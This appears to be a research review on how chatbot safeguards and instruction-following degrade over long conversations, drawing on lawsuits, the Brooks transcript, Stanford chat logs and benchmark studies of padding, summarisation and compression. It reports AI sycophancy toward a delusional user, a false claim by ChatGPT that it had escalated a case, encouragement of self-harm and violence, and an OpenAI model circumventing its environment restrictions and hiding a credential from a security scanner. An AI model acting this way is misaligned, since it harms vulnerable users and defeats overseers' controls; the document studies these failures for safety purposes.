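In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. Their account, in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), is one of the clearer allegations of change over time. For nearly three years he used ChatGPT only occasionally, on subjects such as homework and hiking routes. In January 2026 he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult, and over the next three months, the family says, the conversations moved on to nihilism and then to death. He asked directly about ending his life on 30 March, more than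 six weeks after GPT-4o had left the app, so he was probably using a newer model. If the family is right, the topic changed gradually. But their account includes no earlier mention of suicide, so there is no early reply to compare with the one he received in March.

### The Brooks transcript

The record of Allan Brooks's conversations is more useful, because an outside researcher has read all of it. Brooks, a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 in a delusion, encouraged by ChatGPT, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years, obtained the full transcript with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) notes that it runs to over a million words, longer than all seven Harry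 Potter novels combined. Adler left OpenAI with a public warning about the industry and is not a neutral reader, but he did not rely on passages chosen by either side in a lawsuit.

Adler used classifiers built by OpenAI to analyze ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Futurism reports that the classifiers marked more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* says the sample contained 200 messages. The results show that OpenAI had tools that could have raised a warning, but because Adler ran the classifiers afterward, they don't show that the company received one at the time.

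A single average for the whole transcript can't show whether agreement increased, but it limits how much it could have. If Adler drew his 200 messages evenly from start to finish, ChatGPT must have agreed unwaveringly in at least 55% of the first third to average 85% overall, even if it did so in every later message. By this estimate, agreement was already the norm in the first week, so ChatGPT either shifted quickly from balanced to flattering or was flattering from the start. Scores for each day would show which. The classifiers also measure agreement, not refusals or crisis referrals.

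At the end of the episode, Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely told him that it had sent the conversation for human review and marked it as a severe incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT can't do either. A distressed user who believes that staff are already reviewing his case may stop looking for help elsewhere. The false claims came in a very long conversation, but a model that doesn't know its own features could make the same mistake in its first reply.

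Fortune (2025), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Brooks eventually broke free with help from Gemini. Gemini may have been more skeptical because it presumably saw little or none of the three weeks of earlier messages, or because it was a different model. Asking ChatGPT the same question in a new conversation with its memory turned off could have separated the two explanations.

### The Stanford chat logs

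The largest collection of such records comes from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. A language model checked every message for 28 behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. *DelusionEval* replays parts of these logs to other models.

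The logs contain fewer long conversations than the size of the collection suggests. The 19 people had 4,761 conversations, with a median length of 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. For 12 of the 14 people who had more than one conversation, their longest conversation came in the first half of their history, and for four of them it came in the first 6%. Conversations therefore did not simply grow longer over time, and a person could be months into a delusion but only a few messages into the current conversation.

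Moore and colleagues report that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Chatbot claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations. The researchers suggest that such messages might prolong conversations or result from heavy use, and that safeguards in these areas "may degrade in multi-turn settings".

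Their statistical test can't confirm the last suggestion, that a chatbot becomes more willing to express romantic interest as a conversation goes on. For each message, they predicted the number of messages still to come, controlling for the message's relative position in the conversation. A message at a fraction *p* of the way through a conversation of *L* messages has (1 − *p*)*L* messages after it. If *p* is fixed, only *L* can vary, so the test in effect compares long conversations with short ones. It shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. To test for a change within a conversation, the researchers would have to compare early and late messages from the same conversations.

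The results on crises have the same gap. Two of the researchers checked every message that the software had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. In 56.4% of these cases the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The 9.9% figure is less certain than it looks, because human raters who reviewed ten chatbot messages marked as facilitating self-harm agreed with the software on only three. In response to the 82 confirmed messages about violence, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although one passage of the paper gives the latter figure as 17%, apparently by mistake.

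The main results combine crisis messages from every stage of a conversation, so they don't show whether referrals became less frequent as conversations went on. Sixty-nine messages would be too few to detect anything but a large change. Splitting them into an earlier and a later half could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the two referral rates by chance alone. The real uncertainty is larger because the messages come from a handful of people, some of whom were in crisis repeatedly. The findings do show that referrals were unreliable overall, in a group where they mattered a great deal.

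### Missing replies, changing models and selected cases

A full transcript preserves the order of events, which excerpts in a complaint may not, but it can still omit some of the chatbot's replies. ChatGPT creates a new branch of a conversation whenever the user edits a message or asks for a different reply, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch of each conversation. If a model refused a request and the user tried again until it complied, the log they analyzed would contain only the compliant reply. Refusals may therefore have been more common than the logs suggest, particularly among users who had learned to ask again. The researchers also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can affect a reply without appearing on the user's screen.

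The product also changed while people were using it. One person's log in the Stanford collection covers 1,006 days. Of the messages whose model the researchers could identify, GPT-4o wrote 81% and GPT-5 wrote 11.8%, but they could not estimate the model for nine participants. If replies got worse in someone's third month, a model update could be the reason. The alleged rule change in the middle of the Raine case presents the same problem. An analyst would need the date of every update to separate the effects of updates from those of a longer conversation.

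The number of messages in a conversation can understate how much of the past the model can draw on. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI turned ChatGPT's memory on by default, and that by March it had recorded Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". With memory on, a new conversation can begin with some context from earlier ones. One participant in the Stanford study carried context over by hand, asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality and pasting it into one conversation after another.

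These records all come from cases in which something went wrong. People sue after a death or an injury, and the Stanford team recruited people who reported harm, then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Equally long conversations in which the chatbot kept offering help would not appear in either source. The records therefore can't show how often safeguards fail in long conversations, or whether they fail more often there than in short ones. A useful comparison group would be people who began with similar disclosures and talked for just as long without reporting harm, and the developers have those conversations. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized records of harmful episodes with independent researchers, including borderline ones in which nobody reported harm.

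## Refusals when harmless text is added

Tests that add harmless filler text can isolate the effect of length, which lawsuits and chat logs cannot. If length alone weakens safeguards, models should refuse harmful requests less often as the filler grows, whatever the filler is about.

### Harmful tasks with long padding

Hadeliya and colleagues published the most direct test of this kind in December 2025. They ran four models on the AgentHarm tasks, which use simulated tools. The public test set has 44 distinct tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and each task comes in four versions. The researchers chose the easiest version, which names the first tool to call and lists the steps, so that failures would more likely come from the added text than from poor planning. They also gave the models harmless tasks with the same added text. In the main comparison, this text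 was random tokens placed after the task description.

| Model (input limit) | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano (1 million tokens) | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast (2 million) | About 80% without padding, falling gradually from 5,000 tokens to half that rate at 200,000 | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000, zero at 200,000 |
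| DeepSeek-V3.1 (128,000) | Slight fall up to 50,000 tokens, then a jump near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points at the longest padding |
| GPT-5 (400,000) | Very high at every length up to 150,000 | Stable up to 10,000, the longest padding tried |

Hadeliya and colleagues report that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate falls as the context gets longer, but they give two different figures for the size of the drop. In their abstract, the rate falls to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but in their results it halves, which would leave about 40%.

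GPT-5 refused so many tasks from the start that its refusal rate could hardly rise, but the rate did not fall as padding was added either. DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to a simple weakening of safeguards. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less and scored higher on the harmful tasks. Near its input limit, refusals jumped and its score on harmful tasks returned to about its starting level.

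### When lost ability looks like a change in safety

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell as the random text grew longer, but its score on harmful tasks collapsed over the same range, and at 200,000 tokens it completed none of the harmless tasks. One possible reason is that the model could no longer pick out the task from the random tokens, so it neither refused the task nor carried it out. Measuring only refusals would have suggested a dangerous loss of safety, while measuring only completed harm would have suggested an improvement.

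In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value as padding increased from zero to 200,000 tokens. A rough calculation suggests that lost ability contributed more to this fall than refusals did, so the lower score could be mistaken for better safety. If *r* is the refusal rate and *a* is the model's ability to complete a task it accepts, the harm score is about (1 − *r*) × *a*. Over that range, 1 − *r* fell from 0.95 to 0.60, or to 0.63 of its starting value, and the score on harmless tasks, which can stand in for *a*, fell to half. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.5 gives 0.32, close to the observed third. The calculation is approximate because a model may also refuse some harmless tasks, and a model that refuses partway through can still receive partial credit.

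Some of the new refusals may reflect safety training. GPT-4.1-nano began to refuse tasks about financial fraud and illegal activities more often at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than in other categories, while its scores on harmless tasks stayed fairly stable until 100,000. If the model had refused only because it couldn't handle the input, the subject of the task should have mattered less. But the 44 tasks were split across eight categories, and five or six tasks per category are too few to settle the question.

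Delayed refusals, in which the model calls at least one tool before it declines, made up a small share of all refusals, but that share grew with padding, mainly in Grok 4 Fast. A model that searches for a victim's details and then declines to send the threatening message counts as having refused, although part of the harm may already have happened.

Refusals may not all come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three layers that can be combined in a single refusal rate: a provider's classifier that stops a request, the model's own written refusal, and a filter that checks the finished reply. The provider's classifier stopped 18.6% of the 97 harmful prompts sent to Claude Opus 5. Hadeliya and colleagues reached most of their models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, and could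 not separate the effects of such filters from the models' behavior. If a filter handles very long inputs differently from short ones, the refusal rate could change even if the model's own behavior did not.

### The kind of padding and its position

Random tokens don't resemble anything in an ordinary chat, so how far these results apply depends on the kind of padding. Hadeliya and colleagues tested all four kinds on GPT-4.1-nano and found that harm scores were highest with fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles on the subject of the task, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Readable text seems to have preserved more of the model's ability, including its ability to do harm. If so, a safety test that uses only random tokens would understate how much harm a model could do after a lot of normal prose.

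The descriptions of other tasks are also not really harmless filler, because Hadeliya and colleagues drew them from both the harmful and the harmless tasks in AgentHarm's validation set. The model was told to complete only the first task, so a poor score with this padding may mean that it confused the tasks. Grok 4 Fast's scores showed no clear ranking of the four padding types and converged between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

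Both models' harm scores fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models handle short distances between an instruction and the response better because training rarely includes very long ones.

In a conversation, a new request comes after the older text, so tests that put padding before the task match real chats more closely. The refusal rates in the table come from tests that put the padding after the task, as if a user asked for something harmful and then pasted in about 150,000 words of nonsense before the model could reply. These tests probably overstate how much ability a model loses in a real chat of the same length. They are closer to cases where a model receives instructions at the start of a session and has to follow them much later, which is a separate problem from refusing a new request.

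### Declining without a safety reason

*Prompt Design at Scale*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found a much steeper rise in refusals, even though its questions were harmless. It used a fictional encyclopedia with 8,780 entries on star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated the entries, so no model could have learned the facts in training. One question stated that a star was 500 thousand kilometers wide and asked whether that was right. The encyclopedia gave the width as 412 thousand, so a good reply would correct the number. Each model received increasingly long portions of the encyclopedia, and the table shows how often it declined to answer.

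| Model | 2k tokens | 16k | 64k | 128k | 256k | 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

All five models refused more often at their longest input than at 2,000 tokens, although some models' rates fell at points in between. Each percentage covers 240 replies to only 20 different questions, and most of the questions changed with each length. To check whether harder questions caused the increase, the study also used the same 20 questions at every length, and refusals still increased.

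The models typically declined by stating that they had insufficient information. These replies are not safety refusals, because the width of an imaginary star is harmless information. The experiment gives no evidence that Claude Haiku, which declined most often, would also refuse dangerous requests more often.

Losing the ability to find facts explains only part of the rise. At 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the direct questions about the encyclopedia correctly, yet Claude Haiku declined 70.4% of the false-premise questions, in which the user had stated a wrong fact. The preprint suggests that training may penalize confident errors and so push models toward declining, but testing this would require comparing each model with a version that had not received that training. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku did start to miss facts. It answered 38.3% of the direct questions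 correctly when the encyclopedia was in plain text and between 82% and 87% in the three other formats.

The preprint also reports that no model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts at questions about facts that the encyclopedia did not contain. Declining was the correct response to these questions, so a model that had stopped answering anything would also get a perfect score. The preprint acknowledges this weakness. A safety test that contains only harmful requests likewise cannot distinguish a careful model from one that no longer works.

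The preprint also tested rule-following by adding instructions instead of reading matter. A model had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include, words to avoid and an exact closing sentence. Software checked every rule. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all of them in 93.8% of its essays. That fell to 23.8% with 40 rules and zero with 80. No other model exceeded 1.9% with 80 rules, and all five were at zero with 120.

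Some of this fall would happen even if models followed each rule as reliably as before. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in under 2% of essays (0.95^80 ≈ 0.017). But five of the rules were in every prompt, and by 80 rules no reply followed all five. Adding other rules therefore made the models worse at rules they had followed before. Some rules may have made others harder to follow, since an essay that must include dozens of required words is harder to keep within a word limit.

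Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's adherence by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. The rules concerned form rather than safety, so the results show how competing demands affect instruction following in general. A long conversation may add competing demands as well as text if the user keeps giving new instructions.

### Unrelated and related text

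Other researchers have kept the harmful question fixed and varied the subject of the text around it. Some used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context window. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random articles on safe subjects such as gardens. If added text alone were enough to weaken safeguards, the models should have given more unsafe answers with the random articles than with no documents.

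All five models gave the fewest unsafe answers when given random articles. Gemma-3-12B, for example, accurately answered 25.7% of the harmful questions with no documents, 74.9% with an article that contained the answer, and 2.0% with random articles. But much of this apparent safety came from replies saying that the documents did not cover the question. When asked about a way of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 with no documents called the request harmful and suggested contacting local authorities or professional organizations. With random articles, it replied that the documents were about gardening and similar subjects.

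Documents prompt a model to answer from them, unlike ordinary earlier conversation, so the same number of tokens of small talk might have produced fewer such replies. The articles were also shortened, presumably to far fewer than the 200,000 tokens in the AgentHarm tests. Still, the result clearly contradicts the idea that adding text always makes models less safe.

Harmless text on the subject of a harmful request can make models more likely to comply. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that models gave more unsafe answers when they received retrieved documents, although 94.7% of the document sets contained no harmful answer. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even web pages that argued against a harmful act or warned of its risks raised harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. This effect was strongest when the page was closely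 relevant to the request.

These studies disagree about whether the amount of text matters. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* reports that more documents tended to make models more vulnerable, while *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that behavior changed after a single document, regardless of how many more followed. Both used documents retrieved to match the question, so neither tested unrelated filler. Real conversations are usually closer to these tests than to tests padded with fiction, because what people say before a dangerous request is often related to it.

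In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave four models 400 harmful instructions, each presented alone, with random words, with documents on another subject and with documents on the same subject. The added text was the same length in each case. All four models were least safe with documents on the same subject, and random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The subject mattered a great deal for GPT-4o and its smaller version, but much less for the two Llama 3.1 models. In the full benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave safe replies to 74.2% of instructions given alone and 13.4% of those given with related documents. Together, these results imply that even unrelated text made Llama 3.1 considerably less safe.

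Lu and colleagues then varied the length of the related text. The Llama models became steadily less safe as it grew. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words, which they had selected as the most relevant, and barely changed after that. All of these models are now old, and the main scores exaggerate the effect of adding documents. With documents, a model counted as safe on an instruction only if it responded safely both when the instruction came before the text and when it came after. Without documents, it needed only one safe reply. GPT-4o fell from 73.7% to 40.4% by this measure, but it would have fallen to about 54% even if the documents had made no difference, assuming the two replies were independent.

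### No single decline with token count

In these tests, the effect of added text on refusals varied by model and by length. With the same random padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused more, Grok 4 Fast refused less and GPT-5 stayed about the same. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals dipped and then jumped as the text grew, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose up to 200,000 tokens and were lower at 800,000. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) placed explicit harmful requests in contexts of different lengths. On average, 15 models handled 100% of the requests safely with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000, although individual models varied widely.

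Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash both accept about a million tokens, yet at 512,000 Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% of the false-premise questions and Gemini Flash declined 25.0%. *Prompt Design at Scale* suggests that recall depends on how close a model is to the length it can handle in practice, which may be well below the advertised limit. Token count may therefore not be the right scale, since a length that leaves one model unaffected may be enough to disrupt another.

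A particular model may still become less safe as its input grows, as Llama 3.1 did. But a higher token count doesn't have this effect on all models. OpenAI warned that safety training may degrade in long conversations, and that decline must either be specific to its own models or depend on what the conversations contain.

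## Rules and instructions in long sessions

Rules that a business or user writes into a conversation can become less effective as it gets longer. A company might tell its customer-service chatbot once, in the system prompt, never to promise a refund. As the conversation grows, that rule makes up a smaller share of the input. A 500-token system prompt is a quarter of the text at 2,000 tokens and 1% of it at 50,000. The rule also competes with newer text, including new instructions and documents that contain their own instructions. When the context window fills, the software around the model may replace older messages with a summary that omits the rule, so the model no longer sees it.

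### The first measurements

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li and colleagues measured how well a model keeps following its system prompt during a conversation. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, or sixteen messages. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". Afterward, they went back to each round, replaced the message there with a fixed test question and had the model answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that the text was French. Averaged over 200 conversations, the scores fell gradually as the conversation went on. The model also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could infer only from that copy's messages.

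The 100 system prompts covered language, answer format, character, multiple-choice replies and memorized facts, and none was a typical safety rule. Some test questions encouraged the model to break its instructions, for example by asking a chatbot with a joyful character to describe its most disappointing experience.

Li and colleagues then looked at attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. In the part of the model they examined, the system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the text, the share would have shrunk with every new token. They acknowledged that this decay accompanied the drift but might not have caused it. Forcing the larger model to attend more to the system prompt improved adherence but lowered its general knowledge scores somewhat. This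 doesn't establish that attention decay caused the drift, since boosting attention to an instruction might strengthen it regardless of what had weakened it.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that some newer models pulled their partners toward their own style much more than others did in 20-turn debates.

### Newer models over 25 and 50 turns

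*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer models, ten open ones and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The rules were requests about style and format taken from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns. A simulated user asked 50 everyday questions suited to an invented person's job and interests, and did not press the model to drop a rule. Each question and its reply counted as one turn. An LLM judge checked every reply, and a reply succeeded only if it followed all the rules in force.

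| Rules in force | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | up to 12% |

Part of the 63% arises simply because a successful reply had to follow one rule at the start and three at the end. But models also did worse after the third rule was added than when all three were given together at the start, even though the added rules were closer to the reply, which should have helped if only distance mattered. The rules seem to have interfered with one another, as in the test that put up to 160 rules in one prompt.

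When the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns, accuracy returned to its first-turn level at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41. Even after forty turns, then, the models could follow a new rule as well as they had at the start. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had after the first turn, so the earlier conversation still had some effect.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compares rules that forbid something with rules that require something. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. At turn 2, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. The user then asked the model to keep investigating, and at one of six points requested a detailed report. The table shows the share of reports that followed a given rule, for four of the models.

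| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3, include the incident ID | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
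| Qwen 3.5, end with a fixed tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral's and Qwen's compliance fell steeply even though no one tried to make them break the rules. Gemma's did not, so such a decline is not inevitable. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, which would be worrying because most security rules are prohibitions, but some results don't fit that pattern. Mistral almost never broke the ban on writing in the first person, and Qwen left out the required closing tag in most reports at every depth. The share of reports that broke at least one of the eight rules rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. It showed no steady trend for GPT-4.1.

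Gamage attributes the decline mainly to fading attention to the policy file, but the experiment could not rule out that the model was also copying its own earlier bullet points. In another condition, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools, which increased breaches in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Neutral descriptions of similar length accounted for only 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. As in the tests with filler, the content of the added text mattered as well as its length.

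A weakened rule may still have some effect. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that coding agents, models that write and run software, still followed a standing instruction 55.0% of the time after first failing to follow it. Adherence was more closely related to the number of functions the agent had written than to the number of turns or elapsed time.

### OpenAI's long-running model

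A model that works alone for hours or days has to keep following its instructions for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built for such work. The company had paused access to the model after unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed. Among other problems, it found that its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long continuous runs of work). It trained the model to remember instructions better and reported that the model then "remained aligned through longer rollouts".

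OpenAI did not say how often the models had lost an instruction, how long the runs were, what the training consisted of or how much it helped. The company had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but it can't credit that to the training alone, because it also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it.

The incidents in the post involve more than memory. In one, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI presents this as a result of the model's persistence, though it also shows one instruction overriding another. In a second incident,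 the model split a login credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner and explained this purpose in its comments, so it had not lost track of the barrier.

### When a summary leaves out the rule

Software that runs long tasks usually asks a model to summarize the work as the context window fills, then continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested what survives compaction while a model rebuilds a program from scratch. The opening message contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

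GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. This difference between models may explain part of the increase in losses from the first summary to the thirtieth, because only runs with many summaries reach the later positions. Losses can also accumulate because a model writes each summary from the previous one and can't restore a rule that is already gone. The losses did not explain why models cheated, because cheating began before the first summary.

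Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions. The next summary of the conversation kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover instructions about what to build by rereading its own files, but the other two kinds may exist only in the conversation.

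Models are more likely to break a rule when a summary of the session leaves it out. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a rule, a series of harmless tasks and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After the session was summarized once, models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Three LLM judges checked 81 of the summaries for the rule. Models broke it in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary did not.

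Chen also separated the effect of summarizing from the effect of length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back. Because 5,900 tokens is short by current standards, the result doesn't rule out an effect of length in much longer contexts. The summaries were also deliberately brief. The rule appeared in 88% of summaries limited to 300 words, but in only 23% of those limited to 15 words.

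Summaries mostly affected compliance with company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, where breaches rose from zero to 50%. For actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, the rise averaged 6 percentage points. This difference supports the distinction between written rules and trained refusals. Summarizing did not affect breaches when the policy was in a system message that the software preserved, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the policy came from the user.

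These results are from agents working on tasks. They don't show whether a summary would also drop a user's early mention of suicidal thoughts, which is a more important question for ordinary chats.

### Compressing a request into vectors

Another kind of compression turns text into a small set of vectors, lists of numbers that a model can read in place of words. Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested two such methods, ICAE and ARC, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* They compressed the entire harmful request rather than an earlier conversation, so the model never saw the original words. They measured refusals on their own prompts and on two public sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

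| Model and method | Own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ICAE | 97.4% to 85.9% | 99.0% to 77.0% | 99.6% to 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ARC | 96.2% to 36.5% | 84.0% to 47.5% | 93.5% to 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% to 10.9% | 57.5% to 16.5% | 62.7% to 20.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, ARC | 20.5% to 9.0% | 28.5% to 23.5% | 42.9% to 31.5% |

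Refusals fell after compression in all twelve comparisons. Nguyen and Lin explain that the compression software learns to preserve a text's meaning but isn't trained to preserve the features that trigger a refusal. In the two models they examined, compressed harmful requests no longer produced the internal activity that harmful requests normally produce. Adding a correction to the compressed vectors restored most refusals. On AdvBench, the correction raised Mistral's refusal rate from 20.4% to 81.2%, which was higher than before compression.

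The result is a reason for caution with systems that compress whole requests. In an ordinary chat, the newest message usually stays as text, so the drop might be smaller if only the older history were compressed. Nguyen and Lin did not test this.

### Repeating the rule

Several researchers have tested whether repeating a rule restores its effect. Li and colleagues repeated the system prompt before user messages and found that this worked best in later rounds, though the copies used up much of the context window. In Chen's main test, restoring the rule after each summary brought breaches back to zero in all seven models, using about 47 tokens.

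In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), repeating a rule after the conversation was summarized reduced violations but did not eliminate them. An agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions after it. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. When the user restated the rule in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, possibly because the summary presented the cleanup as work to finish.

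*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD, and LLM judges rated how far the student's behavior drifted from its description. Repeating the full description reduced the drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. A correction written for the specific lapse reduced it by 87%, but the model that wrote the corrections saw scores on the same 18 items the judges used to measure drift, which probably helped it target those items. Intervening only after signs of drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

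Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, based on when compliance with the bullet-point rule had fallen to half. That would be far too late for a rule against revealing passwords. Qwen was already breaking the bullet-point rule in 40% of its reports at turn 5, so an operator would have to repeat a password rule much more often or enforce it with software outside the model.

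## How earlier replies shape later ones

A model may imitate its own earlier replies because of how chat software presents a conversation. Before each new reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, with each message labeled as the user's or the chatbot's. The model continues the text under the chatbot's label, and in-context learning makes the new message resemble earlier ones with that label, including in how far they went along with the user. Nicholls and colleagues cite research in which models gave relevant examples more weight as the examples accumulated, sometimes enough to override patterns from training.

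A model that imitates its own earlier replies can become less safe over a conversation even if length has no effect of its own. Suppose a model gives in to a certain kind of request 5% of the time if it hasn't yet done so in the conversation, and 20% of the time once it has. By the twentieth request, it will already have given in at least once in 62% of conversations, so its average chance of giving in is about 14% (0.62 × 20% + 0.38 × 5%). In this invented example, the whole rise from 5% comes from conversations where the model has already given in. The same tendency could help safety, because a model that has refused once should be more likely to refuse again.

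### Changing only the replies

Researchers can test imitation directly by keeping the user's request the same and changing the replies that come before it. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this with cybersecurity questions from a public forum that either an administrator or an attacker might ask. Before each question, they inserted two identical replies that either answered or refused an earlier copy of it. None of the eight tested models had written these replies.

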